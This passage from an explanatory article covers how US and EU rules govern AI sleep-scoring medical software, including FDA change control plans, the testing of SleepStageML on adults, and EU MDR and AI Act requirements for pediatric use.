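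SleepStageML has such a plan, which covers updates to the model and to how the software prepares the signals. The FDA warns in its letter, reproduced in Innolitics' *SleepStageML*, that the company needs a new clearance if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Extending the product to children would probably require a new 510(k), because it is indicated only for patients 18 and older.

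The manufacturer tested SleepStageML on 100 adult recordings, and it agreed with a majority of three technologists on 84% of epochs. A later version could score differently without another FDA review if it passed the tests in the change control plan, so the plan does not replace a laboratory's own check of each update.

US rules for products already on sale are less settled. Manufacturers must report adverse events, but they can't report a scoring error that nobody notices. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. Congress has told the agency to assess whether it needs new legal powers to oversee that performance, according to the Congressional Research Service.

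### The European position

A company with US clearance still needs a CE mark to sell its software in the European Union. To obtain one under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the manufacturer must support its claims with a clinical evaluation. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and class IIb if the resulting decisions could lead to surgery or serious harm. There is a good case for putting pediatric sleep scoring in class IIb, because the results can influence whether a child has an operation. In either class, an independent organization called a notified body must assess the manufacturer before the product goes on sale.

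The regulation also requires the instructions to specify which patients the product is intended for. This should make European labels clearer than the many US labels that omit age. However, the regulation does not set a minimum number of children for testing, so a product could be labeled for children in Europe after being tested on only a small number of them.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for manufacturers of AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment, which it treats as high-risk. Manufacturers must use data that adequately represent the intended patients, consider whether the system could harm people under 18, and design it so that the staff who oversee it can stay alert to automation bias. Like the US rules, the act lets manufacturers of systems that continue to learn describe some changes in advance, so that they can make those changes without a new assessment.

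These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. Either way, manufacturers of scoring software did not yet have to meet them in December 2026, and the 2017 regulation remained the main legal test.
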